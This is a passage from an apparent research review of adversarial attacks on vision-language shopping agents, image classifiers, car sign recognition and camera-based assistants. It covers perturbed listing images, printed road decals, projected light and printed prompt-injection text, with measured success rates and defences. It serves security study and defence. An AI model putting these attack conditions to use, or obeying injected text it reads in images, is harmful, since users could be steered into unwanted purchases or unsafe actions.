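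The highest attack success rate, 67%, was against an agent that used GPT-4V and also read captions written by a small open captioning model. The researchers had white-box access to the captioning model but not to GPT-4V. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4V, 92% of the captions carried the attacker's message, but the agent acted on it in only 31% of tasks. When the agent had no captions and had to judge the picture from the screenshot, the success rate was 10%.

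A captioning model receives a picture by itself, but in a screenshot the same picture is small and sits beside text that describes the real product. Wu and colleagues varied the picture's size and the presence of a description in a simulation. The attack succeeded 55% of the time when the picture was large and had no description, 29% when it was small, and 13% when it was small and had a description beside it.

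### Why the changing page is part of the channel

Han and colleagues asked whether a single altered listing image could still get a shopping agent to click on it when the page around it changes. A seller prepares the image once, but the site controls its position, its thumbnail size and the products around it, all of which can change between visits.

The numbered labels the model uses to pick page elements also change. If the seller's listing is number 7 today and number 12 tomorrow, a perturbation that always makes the model answer "7" will make it click somebody else's product tomorrow. The attack has to make the model answer with whichever number the listing has on that page.

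Finally, the agent's software keeps only the label and the action from the model's answer, so the model can output long praise of the seller's product without the agent clicking on it. When the researchers prepared the attack without accounting for this step, its average success rate was 70.4%, compared with 91.9% for the full version.

### How the test worked

The researchers ran 2,250 tasks, 1,710 on 13 public websites and 540 in VisualWebArena's shop. The public sites included Amazon, Walmart, Airbnb, the tutoring site Preply and Care.com, a site for finding babysitters and other home help. The researchers tested four agent configurations using six open vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. Most of the six models date from 2023 or 2024.

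While preparing the image, the attacker had white-box access to the model and the agent's code. During the test, the attacker controlled only that image and didn't know the user's exact request. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

The test included only tasks that the agent had completed correctly without an attack, by choosing a listing other than the attack's target. Each successful attack therefore changed the agent's decision. Because of this selection, accuracy without an attack is 100%, far above what these agents would achieve on an ordinary mix of tasks.

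The attack succeeded in 85.4% to 96.2% of cases, depending on the agent configuration, averaging 91.9%. The strongest earlier attack averaged 17.4%. When the altered listing was visible but irrelevant to the request, the agents chose it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time, so the image's effect depended on the listing being relevant.

The researchers also followed one of the agents, SeeAct, to the end of the task. It clicked on the attacker's listing in 90.0% of cases and completed the purchase, booking or selection in 86.9%. The 265 runs that stalled after the click usually did so because of login pages or pop-ups. The agent strayed from the task on its own in only 25 of them, and it rarely reversed its choice after clicking on the wrong listing.

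### New page layouts

The 91.9% average comes from page arrangements the attacker used while preparing the image. In a separate comparison, the image appeared in a new position or beside new products. The table shows average success over five models with SeeAct, first on familiar arrangements and then on new ones.

| Type of listing | New attack | 2025 attack by Zhang, Li and colleagues | 2024 attack by Wu and colleagues |
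|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 93.8% → 91.0% | 17.6% → 5.9% | 15.0% → 1.1% |
| Accommodation | 94.4% → 91.0% | 18.6% → 9.0% | 15.9% → 2.8% |
| Tutoring | 91.2% → 87.6% | 18.4% → 8.2% | 15.6% → 0.8% |
| Home services | 74.0% → 67.8% | 9.6% → 3.2% | 9.3% → 0% |

The earlier attacks' success rates were already low and mostly disappeared, while the new attack's fell by 3 to 6 percentage points. The 2024 attack's drop is unsurprising because it was prepared on a single screenshot.

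The comparison with the 2025 attack is less fair. Zhang, Li and colleagues designed it to send an agent to a fixed web address, which is the same command on every page. Han and colleagues changed the goal to a click on one fixed label, which may belong to a different listing once the page changes. This change therefore caused some of the collapse. The adapted version also had half the original's perturbation budget.

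A more controlled test used 420 retail tasks with four suitable products on each page. The attack's average success rate fell from 97.4% with one unfamiliar neighbour to 91.4% with three when the picture stayed in its usual place. Moving the picture lowered the success rate more, and changing both its position and its neighbours reduced it to 80.0% in the hardest condition. Layout still offers some protection, but much less than the results of earlier attacks suggested.

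### Thumbnail size

The attack did worst on home services, a category represented only by Care.com. Han and colleagues attribute this to the site's smaller thumbnails and to requests that depend on facts, such as a babysitter's experience, rather than on appearance.

A separate test of size used pages with four equally sized pictures. The average success rate was 97.4% when the altered picture filled 10% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 62.8% at 2%. In a 1280×720 screenshot, those shares correspond to squares about 304, 215 and 136 pixels wide.

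The researchers prepared a new image for each size, so the attacker knew in advance how large the thumbnail would be. A real seller's picture may appear at different sizes in search results, on a phone and on the product page. The test doesn't measure how well one image works across those sizes, and the 62.8% may be too high for a small thumbnail of unexpected size.

Seip and Hein, whose product attack appeared in the previous section, found a similar decline on an imitation of Airbnb. Models chose their altered listing 50.5% of the time on average, compared with 83.7% in their imitation shop. The booking page had smaller pictures, but it also showed eight listings instead of five and gave prices and ratings, so size explains only part of the difference. Results on the booking page varied widely by model, with Qwen3-VL choosing the altered listing 89.4% of the time and GLM-4.6V 25.5%.

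### Recompression, blur and noise

A shop could process every picture to try to destroy perturbations. Han and colleagues measured how this affected the attack and the agents' ordinary work.

| Processing applied to every product image | Attack success | Normal task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Blur | 82.5% | 100% |
| Noise of up to 8/255 | 81.4% | 90.2% |
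| Noise of up to 16/255 | 45.7% | 58.5% |

Survival was about 82% after JPEG compression and 90% after blur. Only the strong noise halved the attack's success, but it also made the agents fail more than two in five of the tasks they had previously completed, which a shop would be unlikely to accept. Some of the remaining 45.7% may not be caused by the perturbation, since an agent that can no longer see the products properly will sometimes pick the attacker's listing by mistake.

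JPEG compression also lowered normal accuracy surprisingly far, by more than a tenth. Little of this loss probably comes from selecting tasks that agents had completed once and might fail by chance on a second run, because accuracy stayed at 100% after blurring. Blurring was the only processing step with no measured loss of accuracy, and it reduced attack success by about 9 points.

Results from other shopping experiments differ on how much processing helps. In Seip and Hein's test, after JPEG compression at quality 75, most models chose the altered product at close to the chance rate (20%). A blur about as strong as Han's reduced the rate to about 25%. The perturbation budget was 8/255, half of Han's, which could explain the difference.

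Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, also used 8/255, but their attack mostly survived compression and blur. They showed agents 200 simulated shop screens with one cheap and one expensive product and asked for the cheapest. An agent based on the open model Qwen-VL chose the expensive product 82% of the time with the perturbation and 4% without it. The 82% rate fell to 72% after JPEG compression at quality 50, which is harsher than either of the other tests, and to 68% after blur. Accuracy without the perturbation fell only from 96% to 94% with compression and 92% with blur.

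The budget alone can't explain results this far apart. Qian and Kang's attacker had an easier task, with a layout known in advance and only two products. Seip and Hein attacked newer models, and their image had to win from any position against four changing competitors. A harder task probably makes the same compression more damaging, because a small weakening is enough to make a barely successful attack fail. Testing this would require varying task difficulty and compression together, which none of the three studies did.

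Compression at quality 75 could remove nearly all of a shopping attack's effect or less than a fifth of it, so a survival figure from just one of these papers is a poor basis for a defender's policy on images.

### An unfamiliar model cost the attacker more than recompression

Han and colleagues also prepared images on one model and tested them on others. Between close relatives, such as successive versions of MiniCPM, success remained between 81.2% and 93.5%. Between unrelated families, it was far lower:

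| Prepared on | Tested on | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | 15.0% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | 4.5% |

JPEG compression lowered the attack's average success rate from 91.9% by about 17 percentage points. Using the attack on a model it wasn't designed for lowered the rate by 68 to 87 points, so in this study not knowing the model was a much greater handicap than recompression. In every pairing, the perturbation still raised the probability that the unrelated model assigned to the attacker's intended click, but usually not enough to cause that click.

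Qian and Kang found the same order in a small additional test. Their attack's success rate fell from 82% to between 39% and 52% on models with a different vision component, a larger drop than either JPEG compression or blur caused.

Four pairings of older models are weak evidence for a general rule, and each image was prepared on only one model. An attacker who doesn't know the target can prepare an image on several. When Qian and Kang used two models instead of one, the success rate rose from 13% to 41% on GPT-4o, from 11% to 39% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 9% to 35% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those three models are now old, and each only had to give one answer about a screen whose layout the attacker knew. Seip and Hein prepared images on three models, but the images had almost no effect on two newer, smaller commercial models.

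How well an attack transfers also depends on the attacker's goal. Perturbations that make a model misrecognise an object transfer better, as when Grok recommended a worn-out pair of shoes over a new one. This type of attack works if the model misperceives the product and then chooses sensibly based on that mistake, so it doesn't need to produce a particular label.

None of these studies tested an unfamiliar model and recompression together. If the two effects were independent, JPEG compression would reduce the best result in the table from 23.8% to about 19%. The real figure could well be lower, because compression could easily break an image that barely works on an unfamiliar model.

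### No image went through a shop's upload system

Han and colleagues used the live websites but never uploaded an altered picture. Their browser loaded the real page and replaced one existing image with the adversarial version on their own computer, so that no shopper, seller or site would be exposed to the attack. The test therefore includes the browser's scaling, the screenshot and the model's preprocessing, but not any changes Amazon or Airbnb makes to an uploaded picture before showing it in a listing.

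That missing step might include converting the image to another format, recompressing it and making thumbnails in several sizes. The JPEG test gives a rough idea of the effect of one of these. It doesn't cover shrinking an image, compressing it and then scaling it again in the browser, and each site may process images differently.

The other shopping studies have the same gap. Wu and colleagues and Seip and Hein used imitation sites, while Qian and Kang worked with screenshots and uploaded nothing to a live shop. A shopping site could close the gap without risk to customers by sending test images through a private copy of its upload system. Outside researchers could upload ordinary photographs, compare them with the copies the site serves, and apply the same changes to adversarial images offline.

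### How a commercial agent receives a product picture

Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes a tool that lets Claude use a browser run by the developer's application. Claude reads each page through both its underlying structure and screenshots. It therefore normally sees a product picture as part of a screenshot, at whatever size the page displays it.

The screenshot may then be scaled down. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* states that a 1920×1080 pixel screenshot is reduced to 1456×819 for models with the standard resolution limit, while models with the higher limit can take it at full size. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends starting with 1280×720 for most models.

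A thumbnail 250 pixels square fills 3% of a 1920×1080 screenshot, which is between the two smaller sizes in Han's test. Reducing the screenshot to 1280×720 doesn't change that share, but it shrinks the thumbnail to about 167 pixels square, so fewer than half the pixels remain to carry the perturbation.

The developer's software often does this resizing. Anthropic rejects oversized screenshots from its computer and browser tools instead of shrinking them, so each application chooses its own method. Several common resizing methods gave identical click accuracy in Anthropic's own tests, and its guide advises developers to use whichever is convenient. However, the choice of method can also determine whether text hidden by aliasing becomes readable, which click accuracy doesn't measure.

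Recompression at this stage is optional. The sample code in the same guide saves the screenshot as a PNG, a lossless format, so saving it would not further degrade a perturbation that has survived the shop's processing and the resizing.

Two other features could affect whether the attack succeeds. Claude can zoom in on part of the screen before it clicks, so a thumbnail fills more of the image it examines. In Han's test, the attack worked better on larger pictures, but only when the attacker had prepared for that size. The browser tool also reads the page's structure, so the model can get the product's name and price as text. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, text describing the real product made the attack less successful.

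Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes the browser tool as acting on a specific element of the page. This is closer to Han's agents, which use labelled elements, than to agents that return screen coordinates, which Han and colleagues did not study. Their results don't establish that the attack would work on Claude, because they tested no commercial models.

### Defences against an ordinary-looking purchase

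Anthropic trains Claude on simulated pages that contain malicious instructions, and runs classifiers that check screenshots for such instructions, including those embedded in images. The guide gives no success rates for attacks through images, so an outsider can't tell how well these defenses work on cases such as faint text. The classifiers run automatically only with Anthropic's official computer tool, and developers who build their own tool have to ask for access to them.

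A perturbed product image contains no instructions for a prompt-injection detector to find. Han and colleagues tested a detector that scans webpage text for prompt injections, and it reduced their attack's success rate only from 91.9% to 86.5%. A guard that judged whether each action was risky had no effect, presumably because clicking on a product does not look risky.

Another defence gave every element a random six-character label at each step. Average attack success on retail tasks fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but normal accuracy also fell, from 100% to 15.9%, so the agents had mostly stopped working. The models tested were small and fairly old. A newer model might copy such labels without trouble, and the defence is worth retesting on one that can.

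Checking the purchase against the user's request worked better. In Qian and Kang's test, a separate program verified conditions such as the price before the agent could act. This reduced the attack success rate from 82% to 12%, but normal accuracy also fell from 96% to 88%. Anthropic similarly advises developers to ask the user for confirmation before a purchase. Someone who had asked for a coffee machine under $50 would then see that the agent had chosen one for $500.

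Neither check helps much when the user has asked for "a good T-shirt" and every listing fits the request. Seip and Hein designed their test around this case. Asking the model to reconsider its choice lowered the attack's success rate by 27 percentage points on Qwen3-VL, to 67%, and by 0 to 13 points on the other three models. A user who likes the chosen shirt well enough will probably confirm the order, and may never learn that the picture was altered to make the agent choose it.

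## Printed patterns photographed by a camera

When an attacker puts a printed pattern on a road sign or a car roof, the model receives only a photograph of it, taken from whatever distance and angle the camera is at. Printing and photography both damage the exact colours and fine detail that a perturbation depends on, while printed instructions only have to stay legible.

### What ink, distance and noise do to a pattern

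Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours and scanned it to measure how far one printer falls short of a screen's colours. The average chroma, a measure of how vivid a colour is, fell by about 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7. The median colour error was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible.

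Distance then limits how much detail the camera can record. The width of an object in the photograph is

pixels = f × L / d

where L is the object's real width, d is its distance, and f is the lens's focal length expressed in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 cm wide covers 75 pixels at 10 metres and 15 pixels at 50 metres. A stripe 1 cm wide covers one pixel at 10 metres but only a fifth of a pixel at 50, so the camera blends it with its neighbours. Viewing angle has a similar effect in one direction. A sign turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide.

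Changes in overall brightness matter much less. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) simulated several kinds of damage, one at a time, on 1,000 pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks made with two of their three methods, and fewer than 20% with the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the attacks made with iterative methods. The simulation didn't include shadows or glare, which change one part of a print more than another.

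### Printed photographs in 2016

In their main experiment, Kurakin and colleagues printed perturbed pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and fed the photographs to an Inception-v3 image classifier to which they had white-box access. They used 102 pictures for each combination of attack method and perturbation budget, and counted each photograph separately.

The table covers only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. It shows survival, the share of these pictures that the classifier still labelled wrongly in the photograph. "Confident errors" are pictures the researchers chose because the classifier gave its wrong answer with a probability of at least 80%.

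| Attack and budget | Random pictures | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step, 16/255 | 87.5% | 94.9% |
| Single-step, 2/255 | 38.9% | 50.5% |
| Iterative, 16/255 | 59.6% | 40.0% |
| Iterative, 2/255 | 28.3% | 19.2% |
| Iterative towards the least likely label, 16/255 | 27.8% | 12.5% |
| Iterative towards the least likely label, 2/255 | 17.9% | 6.9% |

The single-step attack, the crudest, survived best, as it later did on Facebook. At 16/255, the classifier correctly labelled 36.3% of the attack's files and 36.4% of the photographs, so printing and photographing the images barely changed its overall effect. The most refined attack left only 1.0% of the files correctly labelled, but 60.0% of the photographs. Little of its effect remained, since the classifier correctly labelled only 71.1% of photographs of the unaltered pictures.

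The right-hand column also helps explain why iterative attacks lose so much, a question the Facebook test left open. For the single-step attack, confident errors survived better than others at all four budgets tested, as expected if being far past the decision boundary helps an image survive. For the iterative attacks, however, they survived worse in all eight conditions. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods reach high confidence through subtle adjustments to exact pixel values, which photography destroys.

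The set-up also helped the attacker. The researchers held the phone roughly parallel to the page in normal indoor light, and software used markers on the page to straighten each picture and restore its original size. A camera on a moving car has no such markers.

Ordinary perturbations did worse in a later test in the same style. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which used 113 phone photographs, printing destroyed them and the classifier recognised the pictures correctly. Channel-aware perturbations with budgets of 2/255 to 16/255 often reduced its accuracy to zero. They worked poorly as files, like some of the images prepared for Facebook.

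### The dispute over moving cameras

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2017) that a single photograph is the wrong way to test an attack on a car. A car sees a stop sign from many distances as it approaches, and a perturbation that works at one distance may fail at others.

They perturbed 100 pictures of stop signs to fool YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a scene, and another 30 to fool a traffic-sign classifier. They then photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The prints were much smaller than real signs, so these distances represented several metres on a road. One of the attacks had a very large perturbation budget, 51/255, because the researchers wanted to show that even strong perturbations would fail.

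| Prepared against | Attack | Survival at 0.5 m | Survival at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Single-step | 22% | 18% |
| Detector | Iterative | 68% | 14% |
| Detector | Small-change | 49% | 7% |
| Classifier | Single-step | 30% | 78% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 33% |
| Classifier | Small-change | 10% | 0% |

One attack worked much better from further away. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its coarser pattern, which the camera could still record at 1.5 metres. They therefore claim that a perturbation works best at a particular distance, which is not necessarily the shortest.

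The results at 1.5 metres are based on few signs. At that distance, YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered prints from the first group and 30% from the second. The survival percentages are consistent with totals of 28 and nine signs respectively, in which case the 78% would be seven signs out of nine.

Lu and colleagues also attached perturbed prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera behind the windscreen. The detector rarely misclassified the prints. In one drive, it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. A majority vote over recent frames would have overruled those two errors, and the researchers suggest that such a vote would be enough protection.

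Earlier work left open whether a pattern could work from most viewpoints. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) soon showed that one could. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues made their attack channel-aware by preparing each pattern for a range of simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. They had white-box access to an Inception-v3 classifier and randomly chose the wrong label each pattern was meant to produce.

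In simulation, 1,000 flat pictures produced the chosen label in 96.4% of views on average. The figure for 200 patterned three-dimensional objects was 83.4%, with wide variation between objects. The researchers then 3D-printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints:

| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle ("rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
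| Baseball ("espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

A majority vote across views would make these results worse for the defender. A robot that walked around the turtle and combined views like those in the test would very probably classify it as a rifle, because most views produce that label. Voting helped against the 2017 stop signs because it removes rare errors, but it reinforces common errors like this one.

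Still, Athalye and colleagues tested a classifier, which only has to name one object, rather than a detector, which must also find the object in a busy scene. They also didn't test the turtle from a moving car. They note that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of conditions, which makes it easier to see.

By December 2017, three of the four people who wrote the July paper had made printed objects that fooled detectors. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) calls the existence of such examples surprising and reports that they needed large perturbations. The work showed that such patterns can exist, but not how often they would fool a car on the market.

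### Twelve altered signs and four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested that directly in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They drove four recent car models, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States, past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, with one car recognising both.

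The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they relied on transfer from other models. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector and prepared each on two openly available models, which gave six altered versions of each sign. They tried each of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, preparation model and car three times. An attempt succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, so they counted one result per approach to a sign, not per camera frame.

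Two of the 30 combinations worked all three times and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car. The three attacks had an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

Those original rates were also a poor guide to individual results. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, was one of the two that succeeded. The car it fooled also recognised speed-limit signs, which none of the attacks hid.

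With only three attempts per combination, an attack that succeeds 63% of the time would still fail all three about one time in 20. Wang and colleagues reply that each drive gives the attack many chances to succeed or fail, and that repeated drives always gave the same result. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four brands.

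All the tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. The cars therefore had far more time to detect the sign than they would in ordinary traffic, where a hiding attack might do better.

### One good look at the sign

The researchers found that some cars keep a recognised sign in memory until they pass its position, which makes hiding attacks harder. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there.

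A hiding attack on such a car has to work throughout the approach, since one good look is enough for the car to store the sign. An attack that makes a car see a sign that isn't there has the opposite advantage and needs to work only once. Suppose that the approach contains m moments in which the car could store a sign, and that an attack succeeds in each with probability x, independently of the others. Then

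hiding the sign succeeds with probability x^m

inventing a sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m

With five such moments and a 50% chance in each, the hiding attack succeeds in 3% of approaches because it must work every time, while the invented sign succeeds in 97% because it only has to work once. The same per-frame rate of 50% can therefore correspond to very different success rates per approach.

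Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to printed signs they had photographed outdoors and given to research models. In each pair of figures, the first is the average success over frames, and the second is the estimated success over a whole approach at ordinary speeds.

| Hiding attack, by year of publication | White-box access | Transfer to six other models |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8% → 6.6% | 42.6% → 14.5% |
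| 2019 | 87.1% → 45.1% | 38.9% → 12.4% |
| 2022 | 47.5% → 5.2% | 35.7% → 11.0% |

A success rate averaged over frames can mislead. With white-box access, the 2018 attack hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the car would have recognised the sign at close range. An invented sign from the 2019 attack worked in far fewer frames than the hidden one, but its estimated success over the car's whole approach was 87.6% with white-box access and 64.2% on other models. The researchers did not test invented signs on the commercial cars.

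The estimates assume that successive moments are independent. But real frames resemble each other, and Lu and colleagues had already observed that adversarial effects are consistent while a detector's ordinary errors are fairly random. If an attack that works in one moment tends to work in the next, hiding a sign is easier than estimated, and making the detector report a sign that isn't there is harder.

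Memory also can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. The one car without memory resisted all six altered stop signs, and the car that two of them fooled had it. Poor transfer to unfamiliar software probably explains much of the low success rate, though Wang and colleagues could not inspect the software to check.

### Decals seen from above

Cameras on drones and aircraft photograph vehicles from much further away. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared printed patterns on a car's roof with patterns on the ground around the car, with white-box access to a YOLO detector. On digital images, the patterns on the ground worked best, reducing the detector's confidence that an object was present by an average of 85.5%. In real photographs, the pattern on the roof worked best because it stayed visible more consistently,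 and it reduced confidence by about 66% to 80%.

Most detectors report an object only when its score passes a threshold, so a drop in confidence doesn't always make them miss the car. If the threshold were 0.5, a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 would change nothing the user sees. A fall to a third of the normal score would usually be enough to make the detector miss the car in that frame, but a system that tracks the car over time might still detect it in the next one.

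Shrestha and colleagues (September 2026) counted success for each vehicle in each frame. They included only vehicles that the model had located without a decal, and checked whether it missed them with one. They also tested an ordinary printed design of the same size, since any object on a roof can confuse a model.

On four simulated-image detectors, the adversarial decals succeeded in 2.9% to 6.8% of cases, while the ordinary design used as a control succeeded in 1.1% to 4.9%. The adversarial pattern itself added at most 2.6 percentage points. Its effect was larger on some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing a box around each object.

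Restricting the attack to colours the printer could reproduce did not reliably weaken it. Across three repetitions, the restricted decals were clearly more effective against three of six conventional segmentation models and less effective against another kind of segmentation model and two of the detectors. The researchers ruled out the number of colours and their vividness as explanations, but could not say why particular colours suited particular models.

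Distance had a much clearer effect. On one segmentation model with white-box access, a decal viewed from almost directly overhead succeeded in 69.1% of cases at 19 to 30 metres, but in only 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. Over all altitudes, success fell from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The success rate varied only between 10.8% and 17.4% with the time of day. These rates come from up to 2,534 simulated views of only three vehicles, so they provide little evidence of how results vary between vehicles.

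In a small physical test, the researchers put printed decals on two toy-scale model vehicles and photographed each with and without the decal, at distances scaled to match the simulated altitudes. Of the 24 pairs, 21 fell within the simulated range. The detector located the vehicle in all 21 photographs without a decal and in every photograph with one.

An attack that failed in all 21 attempts could still have a success rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% with n = 21 gives an upper bound of 13.3% on p, which does not rule out the 12.1% that the researchers cite from simulation. They say the test was too small to tell whether printing had weakened the attack, and estimate that a large enough test would need around 100 pairs.

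Even 13.3% may be too tight a bound. The 21 pairs came from seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position are not independent. If each position counted as one attempt, the bound would be about 35%. The attack also succeeded only 5.1% of the time in simulation against the detector used for the photographs. At that rate, 21 attempts in a row would fail about a third of the time even if printing did not weaken the attack.

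The only physical success came from a pair outside the simulated range, where the camera was closest. This fits the simulated trend with altitude, but one case isn't enough to establish a success rate.

### Projected light and vision-language models

An attacker can also project light onto an object, which avoids the limits of ink but still depends on the surface and the surrounding light. Zhao, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (April 2026), using small open vision-language models and CLIP models, which match pictures to text labels.

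They first added the light digitally to 300 photographs. The accuracy of four CLIP models fell from 93–98% to 11–36%. On questions about a picture, the same kind of image reduced correct answers from 64% to 26% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 63% to 6% for one version of BLIP-2. These results count one answer per picture. They show how the models respond to an added patch of colour, but real light had not yet been photographed.

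For the physical test, the researchers filmed real objects for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod and measured the share of video frames that a CLIP model misclassified. They prepared the light for each scene using frames from the same fixed camera. An attacker could not easily do this with somebody else's moving camera.

The digital results again predicted the physical ones poorly. In the digital test, OpenAI's CLIP model was the most vulnerable of the four, with its accuracy falling to 11%, and EVA-CLIP was the least, at 36%. In the filmed examples, the paper lists EVA-CLIP among the models with higher attack success rates and OpenAI's among those with lower ones.

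For captioning and question answering, Zhao and colleagues present only selected examples from the videos, such as a model that mistook a backpack for a vase. They report no physical success rate for these tasks and tested none of the large commercial models. The examples show that such errors can happen, but not how often a user who asks one question about one photograph should expect them.

The frame counts are also less informative than they look. A six-second video at 30 frames per second contains 180 frames, but with a fixed camera, a still object and steady light, they all show nearly the same picture. A 100% success rate over those frames is closer to one successful attempt than to 180, and it doesn't show whether the attack would still work if the camera moved a step to the left.

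## Printed words read by camera-based assistants and robots

Printed words survive being photographed better than perturbations do because they only have to stay legible. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels used in the previous section, a letter 4 cm tall is 40 pixels tall in the image at 1 metre and 8 pixels tall at 5 metres. Dull ink or a shadow across the paper doesn't change the letter's shape.

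Image models also give printed words a lot of weight. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) explains why CLIP does this. CLIP learned from 400 million web images paired with text, and it represents pictures and words in the same way, so a printed word competes with the appearance of the object it is attached to. The paper cites SCAM, a benchmark on which misleading handwritten labels lowered the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26 percentage points. Digitally added text had much the same effect.

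Developers can't simply stop assistants and robots from reading printed text, because people want them to read signs. But people can read the attacker's text too, so the attacker largely gives up concealment.

### Distance, angle and blur

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, measured how much a camera can degrade printed instructions before they stop working. The attacker knew the name of the system but not what its user would ask. They tested ten models in simulated rooms and city streets, then tested six of them on a small vehicle with a camera in an office, elsewhere indoors and on a road.

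In simulation, the attack succeeded in more than 70% of cases for most combinations of model and task. On the vehicle, its success rate in navigation tasks ranged from 80% to 98%. That rate averaged about 94% across the six models, compared with 94% in the simulated city and 89% in the simulated rooms, so printing and photographing the text caused no visible loss. However, the vehicle tests left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, by far the most resistant model in simulation, where the attack succeeded against it 16% to 35% of the time.

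The researchers then varied the conditions on the vehicle and asked ten volunteers to rate the text's legibility from 1 to 5. The table shows the average results for the six models.

| Condition | Legibility to people | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 5 | 93.2% |
| 3 metres | 4 | 76.5% |
| 4 metres | 3 | 59.7% |
| 5 metres | 2 | 23.0% |
| Seen from 45 degrees to the side | 4 | 70.5% |
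| Seen from 60 degrees to the side | 3 | 14.7% |
| Strong blur from uneven ground | 2 | 41.2% |
| Night | 3 | 85.5% |

Most attacks failed from a distance or at a steep viewing angle, but darkness had little effect. At 60 degrees, no model followed the text more than 31% of the time, although the paper calls the attack highly robust to viewpoint.

People's legibility ratings were a poor predictor of whether an attack would succeed. Attacks using text rated 3 succeeded from 15% to 86% of the time. In simulation, turning the text by 45 degrees left its legibility rating at 5 but roughly halved the attack's success rate. When the object carrying the text filled 5% of the picture, people still rated the text 4, but the attack succeeded in only 32% of cases in the city and 44% indoors. At 3% of the picture, success fell to 2% in the city and 15% indoors. The models in this study date from 2024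 or earlier, and newer ones may read small or tilted text better, which would extend the attacker's range.

The researchers used a lenient measure of success. They counted any output that contained the attacker's target word, so a model that quoted the sign and rejected it would count as fooled. They also give no rate for scenes without the text, where the output might contain a word such as "stop" for ordinary reasons.

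### Photographs taken with smart glasses

Results from smart glasses were much lower. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Meta smart glasses to photograph printed text in real indoor settings, then gave more than 200 of the pictures to 12 vision-language models. The study tested the glasses' camera but not Meta's own assistant.

The average attack success rate across the 12 models was 27% at 1 metre, 25% at 1.5 metres, 17% at 2 metres and 13% at 2.5 metres. Qwen3-VL-235B, the most vulnerable model, fell from 67% to 29% over the same range. Dim light lowered the average by only about 3 points, and viewing the text at 45 degrees lowered it by about 3.5.

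Both studies tested GPT-4o. At 2 metres, the printed text succeeded against it in 91% of cases on Ling's vehicle but only 5% in the photographs from the glasses. Li and colleagues defined success more strictly. In their navigation test, for example, an attack counted as a success only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the sign. The tasks, the wording and probably the size of the text also differed. A safe distance found in one study therefore gives a defender little evidence about another system.

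The gap between digital and physical results is also unclear. The abstract reports maximum success rates of 96% in simulated settings and 60% in real ones, but the paper's tables show 100% for Qwen3-VL-235B in three of the six physical scenarios. The digital tests used different pictures, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't isolate the effect of printing.

The researchers tested a filter that finds text in the picture, uses a language model to score how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs the suspicious pieces. The table shows the 12 models' average results on photographs taken in bright light from within 2 metres.

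| What the text tried to cause | No defence | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to analyse the scene | 34% | 4% |
| Wrong exit direction | 37% | 3% |
| Stairs described as safe | 49% | 8% |
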